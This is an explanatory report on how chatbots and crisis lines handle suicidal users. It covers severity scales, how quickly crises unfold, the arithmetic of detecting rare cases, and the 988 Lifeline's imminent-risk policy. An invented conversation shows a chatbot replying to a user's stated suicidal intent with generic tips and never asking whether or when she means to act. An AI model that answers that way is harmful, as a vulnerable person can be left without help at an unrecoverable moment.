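# Telling recoverable from unrecoverable moments in conversations with vulnerable users

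## What makes a moment in a conversation hard to recover from?

People who are thinking of suicide talk about it with friends, doctors, crisis line volunteers and, increasingly, chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Most mistakes in these conversations happen at recoverable moments, when someone can still notice and correct a poor reply, either later in the conversation or after it. At an unrecoverable moment, a wrong reply may lead to lasting harm before anyone can correct it. The difference is a matter of degree, and a conversation can go from recoverable to unrecoverable in a few minutes.

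In an invented conversation of eight messages, a woman named Dana asks a chatbot late on a weekday evening to draft an email to her manager requesting a week off. The draft has the wrong dates. Dana points this out and adds that she has hardly slept for a month and sometimes wishes she would not wake up. The chatbot's reply, the fourth message, gives the right dates and some tips on sleep.

Both mistakes are recoverable, but the second is harder to correct. Dana caught the error in the dates herself, but she is much less likely to complain that her remark about not waking up went unanswered. Still, she is in the conversation, nothing suggests that she plans to act on the thought, and the next reply can go back to what she wrote.

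In the fifth message, Dana writes that she has been thinking about killing herself and that nobody else knows. The chatbot replies with a kind paragraph and a long list of suggestions, with a crisis line's number near the bottom, but doesn't ask whether she means to act, or when. This mistake is more serious because no friend or doctor can make up for it. In the seventh message, Dana thanks the chatbot for being nice to her and writes that she has made up her mind, that it will be tonight, and that she is logging off now. The eighth message may be the last thing she reads. If the chatbot takes her thanks as relief and wishes her good night, it won't get a chance to correct the mistake.

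### Irreversible harm, little time, and a person who can leave

The end of that conversation is hard to recover from because death is irreversible, the act is hours away at most, and Dana is leaving the conversation with nothing to bring her back. Recovery would be much easier if any one of these were different. If she were about to send an angry email instead, she could apologise in the morning. If she were talking about some day next year, the assistant could correct tonight's reply tomorrow. If she stayed, the assistant could use a ninth message to ask what it didn't ask in the sixth.

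The risk that Dana will leave is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with danger as such. *Hanging in the Balance* (Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2025) studied conversations from Crisis Text Line, a free text-based counselling service in the US. It notes that people can abandon an online session much more easily than one in person, and that the counsellor can do very little about it. Silence is also hard to interpret. In Mental Health Innovations' *Case study 1*, a user of the UK text line Shout complained that a volunteer had closed the conversation after the user spent about 20 minutes away from the phone. The user had assumed that people would answer when they were free. The same silence from Dana would look identical on the screen but could mean something else entirely.

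One way to combine the three is to compare the time a correction would take with the time left before the act. A correction helps only if someone notices the mistake, reaches the person and gets better help to them before the act. A moment is unrecoverable to the degree that these steps take longer than the time left. Usually nobody in the conversation knows how much time is left.

### Grading severity

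Severity is a separate matter, and clinicians have a common way of grading it. The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, or C-SSRS, sorts suicidal thoughts into five levels. On the form itself, the Research Foundation for Mental Hygiene's *C-SSRS—Screening* (2009), they run as follows:

1. a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up;
2. thoughts of killing oneself, without any thought of how;
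3. thoughts that include a method, without intent to act;
4. some intent to act, without a specific plan;
5. a plan, fully or partly worked out, with some intent to carry it out.

A separate part of the form covers behaviour: attempts, attempts that the person or somebody else broke off, and preparations.

*Love and Suicide*, a study of suicidal behaviour, classes level 1 as passive ideation and the other four levels as active ideation. Researchers who test chatbots may divide the levels slightly differently. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) wrote opening messages for simulated users at three grades: passive ideation (level 1), active ideation (level 2) and intent (level 4 or 5). By these grades, Dana's third message expresses passive ideation, her fifth active ideation and her seventh intent.

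The scale covers a past period, often the last month, so someone who reached level 5 three weeks ago and feels calmer today still scores 5. The score also doesn't measure how many minutes remain or whether the person is about to leave. Crisis line counsellors therefore also judge whether the person is at imminent risk, meaning that without action they are likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon.

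### Severity, influence and repair come apart

Moments differ in how bad the situation is, how much the next reply can change it, and how hard a mistake would be to repair afterwards. These often rise together, as they did for Dana, but one can be high while another is low. The other cases in the table are also invented.

| Situation | Severity | Influence of the next reply | Room for repair |
|---|---|---|---|
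| Dana intends to die tonight and is logging off | High | High | Very little |
| A man has a plan and some intent, but his sister is with him and he sees his psychiatrist in the morning | High | Moderate | Considerable |
| A person has already acted and no longer answers | Highest | Almost none | Only through someone who can reach them |
| A student with no suicidal thoughts is deciding whether to tell a counsellor about past abuse | Low on the Columbia scale | High | Considerable |
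| A user with no suicidal thoughts is about to send their savings to a stranger | None on the Columbia scale | High | Very little |

Nguyen and colleagues provide some evidence for the gap between the first two columns. They call a moment pivotal when the expected outcome varies widely depending on what the counsellor might write next, and they scored real messages on this measure. Messages from texters who did not know what to do or asked for advice tended to score high. Messages from a texter who reported having planned something for at least a week and from another in the middle of a panic attack at work scored low. They conclude that the measure reflects how much difference a reply could make, not necessarily how severe the situation is.

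Two features of the study limit how far this applies to chatbots. The outcome was whether the texter would abandon the session, not whether they survived. And the replies it compared came from a language model trained to imitate Crisis Text Line's counsellors, so a low score may mean only that any trained counsellor would have answered in much the same way. A chatbot with a wider range of replies, some of them very bad, could do a lot of damage at a moment that is not pivotal for a counsellor.

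### What a chatbot cannot do

A counsellor on a text line cannot see the person either, but can write again if the person stops replying, call in a supervisor and, as a last resort, contact the emergency services. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, describes the usual condition for that last step as an imminent or ongoing risk for which the counsellor and texter cannot work out a less invasive plan together. At Crisis Text Line, fewer than 1% of conversations lead to a response from police or emergency medical services, according to *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* (LaForge, Teo and colleagues, 2026).

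A chatbot usually writes only after the user has written. It can refer the user to a person or service outside the conversation, but it ordinarily cannot call back or send anyone, and if the user ignores the referral, nothing more happens. Nepal and colleagues consider at least an initial refusal an expected response, since many people do not follow up referrals in other settings either.

OpenAI has tried to narrow this gap with an optional feature, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), that lets an adult user name another adult, who has a week to accept the role. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT displays a warning that the company may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short notice without any of the chat.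 An hour is quick for the man whose sister is with him, but it might be too long for Dana, who would also have had to set the feature up beforehand.

That last condition is an obstacle. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that someone in crisis may find the set-up challenging. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that a person can use a different account. OpenAI has a similar alert for parents of teenagers, but Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report that it had not worked as intended. Human review is also a bottleneck. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with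 the disturbing messages it has to read.

Some of these limits also have benefits. LaForge and colleagues interviewed 39 young adults who had had suicidal thoughts, 26 of whom had used crisis text services. One participant was more comfortable knowing that the counsellor could not find out where they lived and send emergency services. Another liked being able to stop at any time without the guilt of hanging up on someone. If chatbots gained more power to locate people and alert others, some users would probably disclose less of the information that every safeguard depends on.

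### More than a million people a week

Chatbots also differ from counsellors in scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. NPR applied the first percentage to ChatGPT's reported 900 million users to get more than 1.35 million people a week. For comparison, LaForge and colleagues cite 1.3 million text conversations at Crisis Text Line, on all subjects, in all of 2022.

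The estimate is rough. NPR combined a percentage from October 2025 with a user count from an August 2026 story, and OpenAI warns that its percentages may change materially as its methods improve. Because these events are so rare, a small detection error can greatly distort the figure. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors would make up two thirds of the 0.15%. The figure also counts people who showed signs during a week. It does not measure how many were at an unrecoverable moment, and most may not have been. Even so, a flaw in a widely used model can recur in thousands of conversations on the same night, whereas the same flaw in one counsellor's habits affects only that counsellor's conversations.

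### Misses and false alarms

A system that responds to such moments must first detect them, and it can make two kinds of error. It can miss a real case, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging something that is not a real case. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real. It depends heavily on how common real cases are, which improving the detector cannot change.

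Suppose a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity scans 100,000 messages, and 0.05% of them, or 50, contain signs of suicidal thoughts. It would flag 47 or 48 of those 50, along with about 5,000 of the other 99,950, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Even if sensitivity and specificity were both 99.9%, two flags in three would be false. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

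A disclosure, a user's direct or indirect statement that they are thinking of serious harm or intend it, can at least be judged from the text. Predicting who will die is much harder. Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022), in *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, followed 18,684 consecutive patients at the psychiatric emergency department in Stockholm, where staff used a short form of the scale at intake. Thirteen patients died by suicide within a week. The best cut-off was level 3 or above, with a sensitivity of 56.5% and a specificity of 75.6%. Of the 3,776 patients who scored that high, seven died within the week, or about one in 540. The researchers also calculated that a hypothetical test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have had a positive predictive value of 1.3% in the same group.

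Bjureberg and colleagues therefore conclude that a score of this kind should guide only decisions in which a false alarm is acceptable, such as whom to assess more fully, and that clinicians should never dismiss as low risk a patient who voices concern about suicide. The rule suits chatbots well. A weak signal can justify asking users directly whether they mean to act, because the question does little harm if the worry was unfounded, but sending the police to someone's home on the same signal would be reckless.

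### Vulnerable people and vulnerable moments

"Vulnerable user" most naturally means a person whose age, illness or history raises the odds of serious harm. This includes minors, people with psychosis or a past suicide attempt, and people who depend on a chatbot at the expense of their relationships with other people. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

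A profile of this kind might well have missed Sophie Rottenberg, whose story NPR reported with her mother's help. She was 29, had worked as a health policy analyst, and had spent the summer of 2024 hiking and climbing. In nearly 1,800 pages of exchanges, she used ChatGPT mostly as an assistant, for recipes, job applications and puppy names. She also told it about suicidal thoughts that her parents, her best friend and her therapist didn't know about, and it recommended 988, the US crisis line. She died by suicide in February 2025. NPR showed the log to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist, who would have talked about those thoughts first and asked what they had been like that day. Rottenberg's mother believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from confiding in people, though nobody can now test this. But the exchanges went on for months, and for much of that time a better reply would still have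 had time to work.

This is a reason to attach the label to moments as well as to people. Nguyen and colleagues write of "points of vulnerability and indecision" within a session. If only people are labeled, someone with a psychiatric history is treated as vulnerable even when asking for a recipe, and someone with no history who is in trouble tonight is missed. Labeling the moment avoids both problems, but the label is easy to lose. Dana could close the chat after her seventh message and open a new one with a harmless-looking question. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes this as unfinished work, since a user may express intent in one chat and then start another. OpenAI now uses safety summaries to carry such context from one conversation to the next, and it consulted psychiatrists and psychologists on how long a summary should keep affecting replies.

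## How long does the danger last, and can it be predicted?

How long a warning should keep affecting a chatbot's replies depends partly on how long the danger lasts. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking people who survived a suicide attempt how much time passed before they acted, and many of the answers are in minutes.

Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, interviewed 82 psychiatric patients in Innsbruck, Austria, within three days of a suicide attempt. Of these patients, 47.6% said they made the attempt within ten minutes of the first suicidal thought of the current crisis, and 74.4% said they made it within ten minutes of deciding to act. A smaller group had been thinking of suicide for at least a day.

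Simon, Swann and colleagues, in *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters*, looked at more dangerous attempts. They studied 153 people in Houston, aged 13 to 34, who had survived attempts that would probably have been fatal without emergency treatment or that carried a similarly high risk of death. Of these, 24% had acted less than five minutes after deciding to, and seven people put the interval at one second. Another 47% had acted within an hour, according to *When?*, a page from Harvard's Means Matter prevention project. The people who acted within five minutes were less likely than the others to have expected to die, but their doctors rated their injuries as no less severe.

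The times between deciding on suicide and attempting it may not be spread evenly from seconds to weeks. In *Slower perception of time in depressed and suicidal patients*, Cáceda, Carbajal and colleagues (2020) found two clusters among 57 people who had recently attempted suicide, which ScienceAlert reported as under five minutes and over three hours. About 40% of the 57 took less than five minutes. *Socio-demographic characteristics, clinical profile and prevalence of existing mental illness* reported that 31.2% of patients at two hospitals in Ethiopia had acted within five minutes of deciding.

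A person in the faster cluster could decide and act between two messages, while a person in the slower one might have time for several conversations. In Innsbruck, 63 of the 82 patients had been in touch with someone between the first thought and the attempt, mostly by telephone and mostly with a partner, relatives or friends. Contact was about as common among those who took ten minutes or less. Sixteen patients told the other person that they wished to die, and 25 felt that they had given at least a hint. In Houston, about a third had told someone or left clues beforehand, and the share was similar for quick and slow attempts. Simon and colleagues think that those who acted quickly had probably told someone before they decided.

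### What the minutes leave out

These figures depend on people's memory of a few extreme minutes. Deisenhammer and colleagues warn that survivors may play down or exaggerate what they did, knowingly or not. The sense of time may also change in a crisis. Cáceda and colleagues asked participants to mark off intervals such as 35 seconds, and those who had contemplated suicide for less than three hours tended to stop sooner, as if time were passing slowly. If the same thing happens during a crisis, a stretch that felt like ten minutes may have been shorter.

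A second problem is that nobody can interview the people who died. In Innsbruck, patients whose crisis had lasted longer than ten minutes scored higher on a scale of intent to die, which suggests that fatal attempts may take longer to develop. Simon and colleagues, however, think their 24% is probably too low for fatal attempts, because earlier studies often classed most suicides as impulsive. *Delineating impulsivity-based pathways to suicide deaths* sorted people who had died by suicide into one impulsive and aggressive group and two less impulsive ones, and found high intent in all three. A single path to suicide is therefore unlikely, but this doesn't settle the timing, because an impulsive temperament is different from a short interval. Deisenhammer and colleagues found no link between the two.

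The samples also leave out everyone whose crisis ended without an attempt. As Deisenhammer and colleagues point out, some people who called a friend in those ten minutes presumably never reached the hospital. The 47.6% is therefore a share of people who attempted suicide, and it does not mean that half of those who begin to think about suicide will act within ten minutes. Most people who mention such thoughts to a chatbot are not about to act.

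The hardest problem is deciding when to start measuring. Two thirds of the Innsbruck patients had attempted suicide before, so their first suicidal thought that day was not their first ever. Heesen, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 survivors in the Netherlands for *The forever decision* and found much longer histories. Suicidal thoughts had typically begun in adolescence. Most participants had started planning years before the attempt (a median of six), but the final decision was often abrupt and followed an event such as an argument with a partner. One woman had long had a plan ready and decided to use it an hour before her attempt, after a disappointing test result. She wondered whether that counted as impulsive. Other participants called their attempts impulsive but planned.

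*Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior* (2023) describes how a person might make a plan during one crisis, set it aside when the crisis passes, and retrieve it quickly in a later crisis, so that the attempt appears to come without warning. The paper cites a survey in which 22% of adults who had attempted suicide in the past month denied having any suicidal thoughts during that month.

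Two other studies fit this account. In *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time*, 1,358 of 2,274 patients reported that their suicidal thoughts had begun on the day of the attempt, and these patients were more likely than the others to have a history of suicidal behaviour. *Preliminary Results From an Examination of Episodic Planning In Suicidal Behavior* asked 50 students about their most recent attempt. Those whose intent to die had been clear most often said they had been planning for at least a year. That sample is small, and students may differ from patients in hospital.

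The short and long intervals are compatible because preparation can take years while the last step takes minutes. A chatbot that waits for the last step may have almost no time to respond, but the user may have mentioned the subject many times before.

### Following the danger hour by hour

Phone surveys let people report suicidal thoughts as they happen, rather than reconstruct a crisis afterwards. In *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues followed 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. For 42 days, participants rated on their phones, from 0 to 10, how much they wanted to kill themselves at that moment and how strongly they intended to. The regular surveys came five times a day, at least 90 minutes apart. On some days, participants also answered surveys every ten minutes for an hour.

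Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average, but the estimate depended heavily on how often the researchers asked. A severe period of suicidal desire appeared to last 9.5 hours based on the widely spaced surveys alone, but 1.4 hours with the ten-minute surveys. Of the 31 participants who reported high intent at some point, six did so only in the ten-minute surveys. A clinician who asks once a week, or a chatbot that asks once per conversation, could easily miss such a peak.

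Intent also changed faster than desire. A rating of intent helped predict later intent for only two to three hours, whereas a rating of desire remained informative for about 20. Suppose Dana, the woman in the invented conversation, had told the chatbot at nine in the evening that she wanted to die but did not intend to act. By midnight, what she said about intent would be poor evidence of her current intent, but what she said about wanting to die would still be informative the next afternoon.

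These averages call for caution because they describe thoughts and intentions, which usually pass without an attempt, and because the participants varied a great deal. The typical participant had had suicidal thoughts on about 1,800 days of their life, so someone in a first crisis may follow a different course. Still, the study gives a reason to treat a statement of intent as urgent and to ask again later, even if the user has calmed down.

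### What delay can achieve

Follow-up studies show that most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide, so delaying an attempt by a few hours may prevent a death. *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* (Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell, 2014) reviewed 177 papers on people who had come to hospital after harming themselves, and estimated that 1.6% died by suicide within a year. Means Matter's *Attempters' Longterm Survival* cites the same review as finding that one in 25 died by suicide within five years, and puts the eventual share among people treated in hospital after an attempt at 5% to 11%.

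The risk of suicide after an attempt remains far above that of the general population, and it persists for decades. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* followed patients for 37 years, and suicides were still occurring near the end of that period. The paper mentions a common estimate that 10% to 15% of people who attempt suicide eventually die by suicide, which means that at least 85% do not.

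The first weeks are the most dangerous. *Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide* followed young people after their first hospital treatment for self-harm. Within a year, 17.25% had harmed themselves again, nearly half of them in the first month, and 0.26% had died by suicide. *Recurrence and mortality 1 year after hospital admission for non-fatal self-harm* covered 136,451 patients of all ages in France. Within a year, 12.4% had returned to hospital after harming themselves again, and about 0.9% had died by suicide. Both studies include self-harm without intent to die, which is one reason their rates don't measure the risk after a suicide attempt.

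Evidence on how an interruption works comes mainly from interviews. Some of Heesen and colleagues' participants described a kind of tunnel vision before the attempt, in which they could no longer think about the people close to them. For a few, it ended when something outside interrupted them, such as a friend's call or the unexpected presence of other people. One woman was completely convinced of her decision until she spoke with her mentor on the phone and came to see it as wrong. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, 12 of 15 people who had attempted suicide described the decision as sudden. One said that the doubts had gone quiet without being resolved. If that is common, a person may be less certain than they sound, and a short delay can give the doubts time to return.

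Interruptions don't always end the danger. Three of the Dutch participants had postponed their attempt after running into obstacles while preparing, such as people arriving unexpectedly. That study recruited only people who had survived a suicide attempt, so it cannot show how often an interruption ends the danger. The hospital follow-ups have a different limitation, because their patients had survived and received at least some medical care, while a person who merely stops texting has received none.

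The evidence supports using delay to get someone through the worst hours, with further help soon afterwards. It doesn't support treating a calmer user as safe for the rest of the month. It also doesn't establish how many deaths a given delay would prevent, because people who survive an attempt may differ from those who die in how strongly they wanted to die and how quickly someone found them.

### Fifty years of risk factors

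A chatbot or a clinician would have more time if they could identify the danger before the person described it. But in 2017 Joseph Franklin and colleagues combined 50 years of research on risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and found that these factors predicted later outcomes only slightly better than chance.

One weakness of that research was that it rarely examined short-term risk. *A Pilot Study Using Frequent Inpatient Assessments of Suicidal Thinking* notes that only 1% of the predictive analyses in the 2017 review covered periods shorter than 30 days, and that most of those used a single assessment. A past attempt can raise a person's risk for decades, but knowing about it doesn't help anyone tell which days are more dangerous. Researchers therefore began using repeated phone surveys. In the pilot study, they surveyed psychiatric patients frequently in hospital to see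 whether changes in suicidal thinking could help predict attempts after discharge.

More frequent measurement does not guarantee a better forecast. In *Examining the predictive utility of suicidal ideation characteristics*, 249 patients received five phone surveys a day for three weeks after leaving hospital. The frequency, duration and intensity of their suicidal thoughts did not predict who would attempt suicide in those weeks. Patients who found the thoughts hard to control were more likely to make an attempt, with an odds ratio of 1.80. For a patient whose risk was otherwise 5%, that would mean a risk of about 9%, which is too small a difference to identify who will attempt suicide. At six months, the association had disappeared in one analysis and reversed in another that accounted for earlier attempts.

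*A controlled examination of acute warning signs for suicide attempts* (Bagge, Littlefield and colleagues, 2022) compared the six hours before a suicide attempt with the same six hours on the previous day. It drew on interviews with 349 patients in five US hospitals, held on average less than four days after the attempt. Each patient was compared only with themselves, so fixed characteristics such as age or psychiatric history could not explain the differences. In the six hours before the attempt, patients were more likely to have had a conflict or loss in a relationship, drunk alcohol, put their affairs in order, or talked or written about death or suicide, including telling someone they intended to die. Their feelings of emptiness and of being a burden were also stronger.

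That last finding matters most for chatbots because it concerns something a user might type. The comparison can show that a sign is more common before a suicide attempt than on the previous day. But because everyone in the study had attempted suicide, it can't show how many people have the same sign and never make an attempt. That number is probably large for a sign as common as drinking after an argument with a partner.

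In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has since 2022 advised clinicians not to use risk assessment tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. It gives the same advice about sorting patients into low, medium and high risk. It recommends that clinicians instead assess what the person needs and how to keep them safe. This advice fits the Stockholm emergency data, in which nearly all the patients above the best cut-off survived the week. A chatbot that kept a hidden risk score for each user would have the same problem on a much larger scale, usually without a clinician to examine the user.

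### The arithmetic of rare cases

Part of the difficulty would remain even with an excellent detector. The share of flags that are correct, called the positive predictive value, depends only on the detector's sensitivity, its specificity and the prevalence, which is the share of conversations that are real cases.

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

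The first term on the bottom is the share of all conversations that the detector flags correctly, and the second is the share that it flags by mistake. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, a million conversations would produce these results:

| Prevalence | Real cases flagged | Real cases missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
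| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 1% |

The detector is the same in every row. The number of real cases shrinks down the table, but false alarms stay close to 10,000 because nearly all conversations are ordinary. A crisis line, where many people write because they are suicidal, is near the top of the table. A general chatbot, whose users mostly want help with emails and recipes, is much nearer the bottom.

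The detector flags 95% of real cases and 1% of other conversations, so a flag multiplies the odds of a real case by 95. If 1 in 100 conversations is a real case, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 95:99, which is almost even. If 1 in 10,000 is, the odds rise from 1:9,999 to 95:9,999, which is still about 1 in 100. For half its flags to be correct at that lower prevalence, a detector with the same sensitivity could raise only one false alarm in about 10,500 ordinary conversations.

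Adding a second test with the same accuracy and independent errors, and requiring both to flag a case, would raise the positive predictive value at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1% to about 47%. However, the two tests together would catch only 90% of real cases. Independence is also hard to achieve, because two models that read the same sarcastic sentence may well misunderstand it in the same way. Asking the user a question is a better second check because it brings in new information.

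Prevalence also depends on what counts as a real case. Conversations in which someone mentions suicidal thoughts are much more common than conversations followed by an attempt within the hour. A single flag can therefore be good evidence that someone has mentioned suicidal thoughts but very weak evidence that an attempt will follow within the hour.

### Recognising a stated danger and forecasting an unstated one

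Software can be quite good at finding suicidal content in text without being able to predict suicide. In *Just in time crisis response*, Bantilan, Malgaroli and colleagues trained a model on messages that 1,864 patients had sent to their therapists. They found relevant passages by looking for places where therapists had responded with suicide prevention measures. Experts then graded what the patients had written, from no risk to a suicide plan. Given one sentence with risk content and one without, the model would rank the first as riskier about 83% of the time. The model simply counted words and ignored their order, so current language models might do better.

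The researchers compared the model's output with experts' reading of the text. They did not test whether the model could identify the patients who would later attempt suicide. A model can agree perfectly with experts and still predict attempts poorly, because most people who express suicidal thoughts do not attempt suicide, and some who attempt it had expressed no such thoughts.

Even recognizing risk is less clear-cut than a single accuracy figure suggests. In *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, Broadbent, Grespan and colleagues trained models on conversations from a regional text-based crisis service, then examined the errors by hand. In 60.6% of the better model's false alarms, the conversation contained signs of suicidality. Of the real cases it missed, 75% included some discussion of suicide, but in 62.5% the client's original concern had been resolved by the end.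 Some of these "errors" may have come from assigning a single risk level to a conversation in which the risk changed, as when a client arrives in danger and leaves with a plan for the night.

Even a model that reads a conversation perfectly can't always forecast danger. When Dana writes that it will be tonight, the danger is in the text, and a model can fail only by missing or misunderstanding it. But if she asks for help with an email, the text may contain no sign of danger, either because she is hiding her thoughts or because the argument that would lead to a decision hasn't happened yet. A model could still notice that she mentions sleeplessness and a recent break-up, but those details wouldn't distinguish her from the thousands of other users who mention them the same evening.

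A direct question can sometimes turn the second problem into the first. If Dana answers that she has been thinking about suicide, the chatbot no longer has to infer it from her sleep. Many of the Dutch survivors thought that direct questions about their suicidal thoughts could have helped, and Deisenhammer and colleagues advise people to ask once too often rather than once too seldom. But a user can deny suicidal thoughts out of shame or fear of what will follow, or can truthfully say no and then decide to attempt suicide two hours later.

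## How do crisis lines handle a moment that cannot wait?

Crisis lines deal with unstated danger by asking everyone about it. In the US, people who call, text or chat with the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline reach one of more than 200 independently run centres. The network dates from 2005 and replaced its ten-digit number with 988 in July 2022. Its centres differ in staff, money and local services, but all must follow the *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2022). A companion guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024): Supplemental Guide*, defines the terms. The Lifeline last revised the policy in June 2024 and scheduled the next review for 27 May 2026, but does not appear to have published a new version since.

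### Two questions for everyone

Counsellors must ask every person whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counsellors may phrase the questions in their own words. The guide recommends asking within about five minutes of the start of a call, or within five to seven messages of a chat or text conversation. Dana's conversation with the chatbot was eight messages long, so a counsellor who kept to this timing would have asked her before it ended.

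The timing matters mainly for the second question, because if someone has already acted, the counsellor needs to know before spending half an hour on the argument that led to it. The first question covers several days because some people find it easier to start with what they thought earlier in the week than with what they are thinking now.

If the answer to the first question is yes, the counsellor carries out a safety assessment, which covers four subjects:

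- desire, meaning thoughts of suicide and the pain behind them, such as hopelessness or loneliness;
- intent, meaning a stated intention to die, a plan or preparations;
- capability, which includes past attempts and current intoxication;
- buffers, meaning whatever may hold the person back, such as other people's support, plans for the future or doubts about dying.

The scheme adapts a theory of suicide by the psychologist Thomas Joiner. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) explains that suicidal desire is fairly common and does not signal imminent risk unless intent and capability accompany it. Buffers may be decisive when desire comes with only one of the other two, but they may make no difference when all three are present.

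This is a plausible way to organise a conversation, but nobody has shown that it identifies the people who are about to act. Gould and colleagues knew of no study that had tested the four subjects against imminent risk. Eight years later, *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper for the Lifeline's administrator, still reported none. The counsellor therefore has to make the final judgement.

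### At imminent risk and still reachable

That judgement concerns two conditions. One is imminent risk, which may be present when someone expresses both a desire and an intent to die and is able to act on them. The other is an attempt in progress, which means the person has already done something in order to die, or something that could kill them regardless of their intent.

A crisis line would probably consider Dana at imminent risk after her seventh message, in which she writes that it will be tonight. Nothing in the message indicates that an attempt is in progress.

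Talking may still help people at imminent risk. According to the guide, there may still be an opportunity to reduce the risk even after someone has taken steps towards suicide, and staff must try to do so before they involve emergency services. A counsellor would therefore treat Dana's message as a reason to keep her in the conversation, and would not assume that only an ambulance could help.

The 988 Lifeline sets no number of hours within which a risk counts as imminent. Drapeau wants a clearer definition and quotes the psychiatrist Robert Simon, who wrote that talk of imminence "casts a spell of certitude where none exists". One alternative is a fixed period, such as the 72 hours used in *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*, a study of a Beijing hotline. The study classed callers as high-risk if they had a plan and would act within that time,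 had attempted suicide in the past two weeks, or had begun an attempt shortly before or during the call. A fixed period probably makes counsellors more consistent. But this definition groups a person who will act in ten minutes with one who will act in two days, although a mistake with the second person is much easier to repair.

*Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People* describes how helpline workers judged how immediate the risk was from the caller's account of an injury, the language the caller used, and whether the caller had a plan and when they meant to carry it out.

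### The least invasive step that works

When counsellors identify imminent risk or an attempt in progress, they must try to involve the person in securing their own safety. The counsellor and the person might write a safety plan that lists warning signs, ways of coping, and people and professionals to contact. The person might also agree to a follow-up call, travel to a hospital, or let the counsellor involve a friend. In some areas the centre can send a mobile crisis team, which provides mental health care on the spot. Counsellors must consider such alternatives before they ask for police, firefighters or an ambulance.

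A supervisor must be available whenever the centre is open, and a colleague with no supervisory role does not count, however experienced. Ideally, the counsellor gets the supervisor's approval before requesting emergency services.

Involuntary intervention is the last resort. The policy allows it only if the person remains unwilling or unable to act for their own safety despite the counsellor's efforts, or if an attempt is already in progress. In either case, the counsellor must request help, with or without the person's consent.

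The centre must then try to confirm that the responders have reached the person, for example by keeping that person on the line until help arrives. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010), an earlier version of the rules, reported data from a New York centre where responders had not seen or transported nearly a third of callers after the centre asked for help. If responders cannot make contact, staff may call the person again, ask a relative to check on them, or ask the police to keep trying.

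A supervisor later reviews every request for emergency services, ideally within 72 hours, even if the person agreed to it. The review form covers whether staff built rapport, sought consent and exhausted the other options. The 988 Lifeline describes the review as a chance to learn and a form of accountability for taking away someone's right to choose. Because the review is required only after a centre requests emergency services, it can catch an unnecessary dispatch but not a failure to send help when it was needed.

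### Which message to answer first

None of this can start until somebody answers. Crisis Text Line used to let its counsellors choose whom to answer first. They read all the waiting messages and went by gut feeling, a method its chief data scientist called slow in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using Data to Help People in Distress Get Help Faster*.

The organisation then began using software to rank the queue. According to an interview in Caring Magazine, the system used a texter's first three messages to identify the most urgent cases, labelled them "code orange" and moved them to the top. One evening in December 2017, after a viral Instagram post had brought in a record number of texters, the system picked out an opening message from someone who had already acted. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that a counsellor replied within 20 seconds and emergency services located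 the texter within an hour.

One version of the model, described in Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, searched the first few messages for features associated with a high-risk rating, which counsellors gave in a survey after the conversation. On more than 45,000 new conversations, it distinguished texters at imminent risk from others with 90.2% accuracy. It raised 52% fewer false alarms and missed 13% fewer cases than the previous version.

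The comparison is more informative than the accuracy figure, because if one texter in 20 were at imminent risk, a model that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate. The actual model also learned to predict counsellors' judgements rather than what happened to the texters afterwards.

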